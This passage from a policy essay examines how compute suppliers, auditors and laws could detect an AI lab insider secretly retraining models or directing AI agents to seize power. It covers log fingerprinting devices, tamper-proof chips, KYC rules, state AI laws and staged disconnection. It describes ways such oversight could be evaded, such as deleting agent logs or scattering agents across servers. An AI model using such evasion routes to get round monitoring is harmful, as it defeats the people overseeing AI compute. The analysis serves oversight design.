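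The device would help against an executive who deletes his agents' logs after someone becomes suspicious. He could destroy the data but not the fingerprints of it that the inspector holds, and the lab would have to explain why it could not produce the matching data. The device would miss work that never left the building, but agents that draft strategy or attack other people's software eventually have to send something out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

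The most ambitious proposal is to seal the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes everything going in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that this processor could certify, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. If someone opened the case, the chip would erase its secret keys.

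The second processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring two keys to start any job above a certain size, one held by the lab's outside directors and the other by its compute owner. But Petrie and colleagues leave open who should set the rules, and anyone who could change them alone would control every chip in the system. Nobody has built these cases yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop related hardware and another four years to deploy it widely. If chip companies started now, the hardware would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

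### Duties, protection and penalties

A compute owner with the right tools still needs a reason to use them, and American law has never given it one for customers like OpenAI. The executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 included duties for cloud companies, but only concerning their foreign customers.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to carry out those duties. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, Lu explains. Companies that failed to comply would have faced civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

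AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. The department does not appear to have finished or formally withdrawn it since. The text on Justia (2024) shows that the identity checks also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so they could survive without Biden's order.

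The government has since imposed a different rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Compute owners therefore have to know more about who some of their customers are, but an insider at an American lab would pass a check of which country the customer is from.

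Laws on AI developers address the insider problem more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes, including changes by insiders, which covers secret retraining almost exactly. But the law does not require a lab to declare how it uses its compute, and its definition of catastrophic risk centers on mass casualties and very costly damage, which a quiet seizure of power might not involve.

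New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors might examine a lab's internal compute use if its own framework covered it. All three laws apply to developers, so they cover Google, which builds frontier models, but not companies that only supply compute, such as Oracle and Fluidstack.

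Federal policy is still mostly voluntary. Trump's June 2026 order does not compel labs to share information about their newest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised in a September 2026 White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not among the six. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will check internal compute use, because the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January.

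A law aimed at insiders could borrow two more rules from banking. American banks are largely immune from lawsuits by customers they report as suspicious, and it is a crime for them to tell those customers about the reports. Similar immunity would help a cloud company that feared losing a lawsuit to Anthropic, and a similar secrecy rule would stop it from calling the lab and accidentally warning the executive.

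Individual employees need protection too. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on the number and loyalty of any accomplices. SB 53 protects lab employees who work on safety risks, but it gives no similar protection to an Oracle engineer or a technician at Abilene who notices something odd.

Penalties would be easier to enforce for failing to keep records than for failing to detect a plot. It would be unfair to fine an owner that looked honestly, since it might still miss seven plots out of eight. But a regulator could easily verify whether the owner had kept its readings for a year, delivered its totals on time and answered the auditor's questions. The law would also have to specify whose statements an owner may rely on. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked that cloud companies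 be allowed to rely on their customers' own certifications about AI models. That would defeat the purpose of this check, since the insider might write the certification.

### Steps short of a shutdown

Compute owners would act on weaker evidence if they had less drastic options. The Commerce Department's proposal included a simple set of options for cloud companies that could not verify a foreign customer. They could refuse the account, restrict it temporarily, monitor it more closely or close it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024).

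A lab and its supplier could agree on a similar sequence in their contract. If the supplier found something it could not explain, it would first save its readings and ask two named outside directors about it. If they had no good answer within 24 hours, the supplier would refuse to move the job to more machines, and then disconnect the suspicious servers from outside networks but leave them running. It could shut down the whole lab only if the outside directors or a judge agreed.

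With these steps, an owner that spotted the retraining on the first day could isolate the team's 800 servers by the third day. If the alarm were false, the lab would briefly lose the use of 0.6% of its machines. If the executive's agents were scattered among many servers, the directors could use the declarations to find them.

Honest managers might welcome such a clause, because it would also stop a supplier like SpaceX from cutting off the whole lab on its own judgment. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement for a similar reason. The main difficulty is with companies like SpaceX and Meta, whose founders can replace any director they dislike, so the second approval would have to come from a judge.

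### Objections, and the measures that avoid them

Lu raises the most serious legal objection. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, not private ones, but a company that searches mainly to help officials can become the government's agent. Compute owners do not currently examine their customers' models, so they could hardly argue that they had always wanted to. Customers who encrypt their data or use confidential computing also have a good case that they expected privacy.

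Lu thinks usage figures are different. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the telephone company records them for its own business. By the same reasoning, officials could probably obtain records of how much compute a customer bought and when.

Lu draws a similar distinction under the First Amendment. The government can usually make a company disclose plain facts if this is not too burdensome. Its legal case is weaker if it asks a cloud company to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, because that judgment is partly opinion. Lu argues that forcing a company to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made that argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help with a locked iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

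Lu was writing about governments that investigate customers, not about insiders. If a lab's board asks for the lab's own records, there is no government search, and the lab can consent for itself. But Lu's argument does rule out the most obvious law, which would order compute owners to look for plots and report them.

A law that only required owners to report plots they happen to discover would be safer. Courts have accepted a similar rule for images of child abuse, which online companies must report but need not search for. But such a law would reward owners for not looking. Automatic reporting of totals avoids both problems, because the owner neither searches for anything nor decides what is suspicious.

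Trade secrets are a second worry. A list of a lab's internal tasks would be very valuable to Google or SpaceX, so the lab should send it to the auditor and never to the owner. One dishonest employee at the auditor could still sell it. Cankaya and colleagues reduce this danger by having the inspector hold only fingerprints of the data, while a separate secure facility checks the data.

When the Commerce Department made its proposal, some cloud companies said that extra safeguards would be an undue burden, and others said that customers would move to foreign clouds, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. That proposal covered a very large number of accounts, whereas a check on frontier labs would cover perhaps ten. An audit team of 50 people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about 0.14% of Anthropic's compute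 bill at its rate in the first half of 2026. A lab that needs gigawatts of machines also cannot easily move them abroad.

The danger of giving the government a powerful tool is harder to dismiss. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could itself centralize information and power. An administration that wanted to punish a lab, as the Pentagon did when it tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers in February 2026, could do so much more effectively if it had a live list of the lab's projects and a switch for its chips. The measures differ a good deal in how far they raise these objections:

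| Measure | Constitutional problem | Risk to trade secrets | Use to an abusive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board obtains the lab's own records | None | Low | Low |
| Suppliers send totals to one body | Probably none, even if a law requires it | Moderate | Moderate if the body is a government agency |
| Lab declares tasks to a private auditor | None if voluntary | High, unless the auditor is very secure | Moderate, since officials could demand the list |
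| Outside sensors and data fingerprints | Little if the lab agrees | Low to moderate | Low without the underlying data |
| Chips that refuse unapproved work | Untested | Low | Very high if officials hold the keys |
| Owner decrypts work or judges its purpose | Serious | Very high | Very high |

The first four measures need no government switch, and a lab could adopt most of them by contract. But the lab's leaders would have to agree, and a chief executive already planning to misuse the lab's AI would refuse. Labs would therefore have to sign these contracts while their leaders were still trustworthy, on terms that a later chief executive could not cancel alone.
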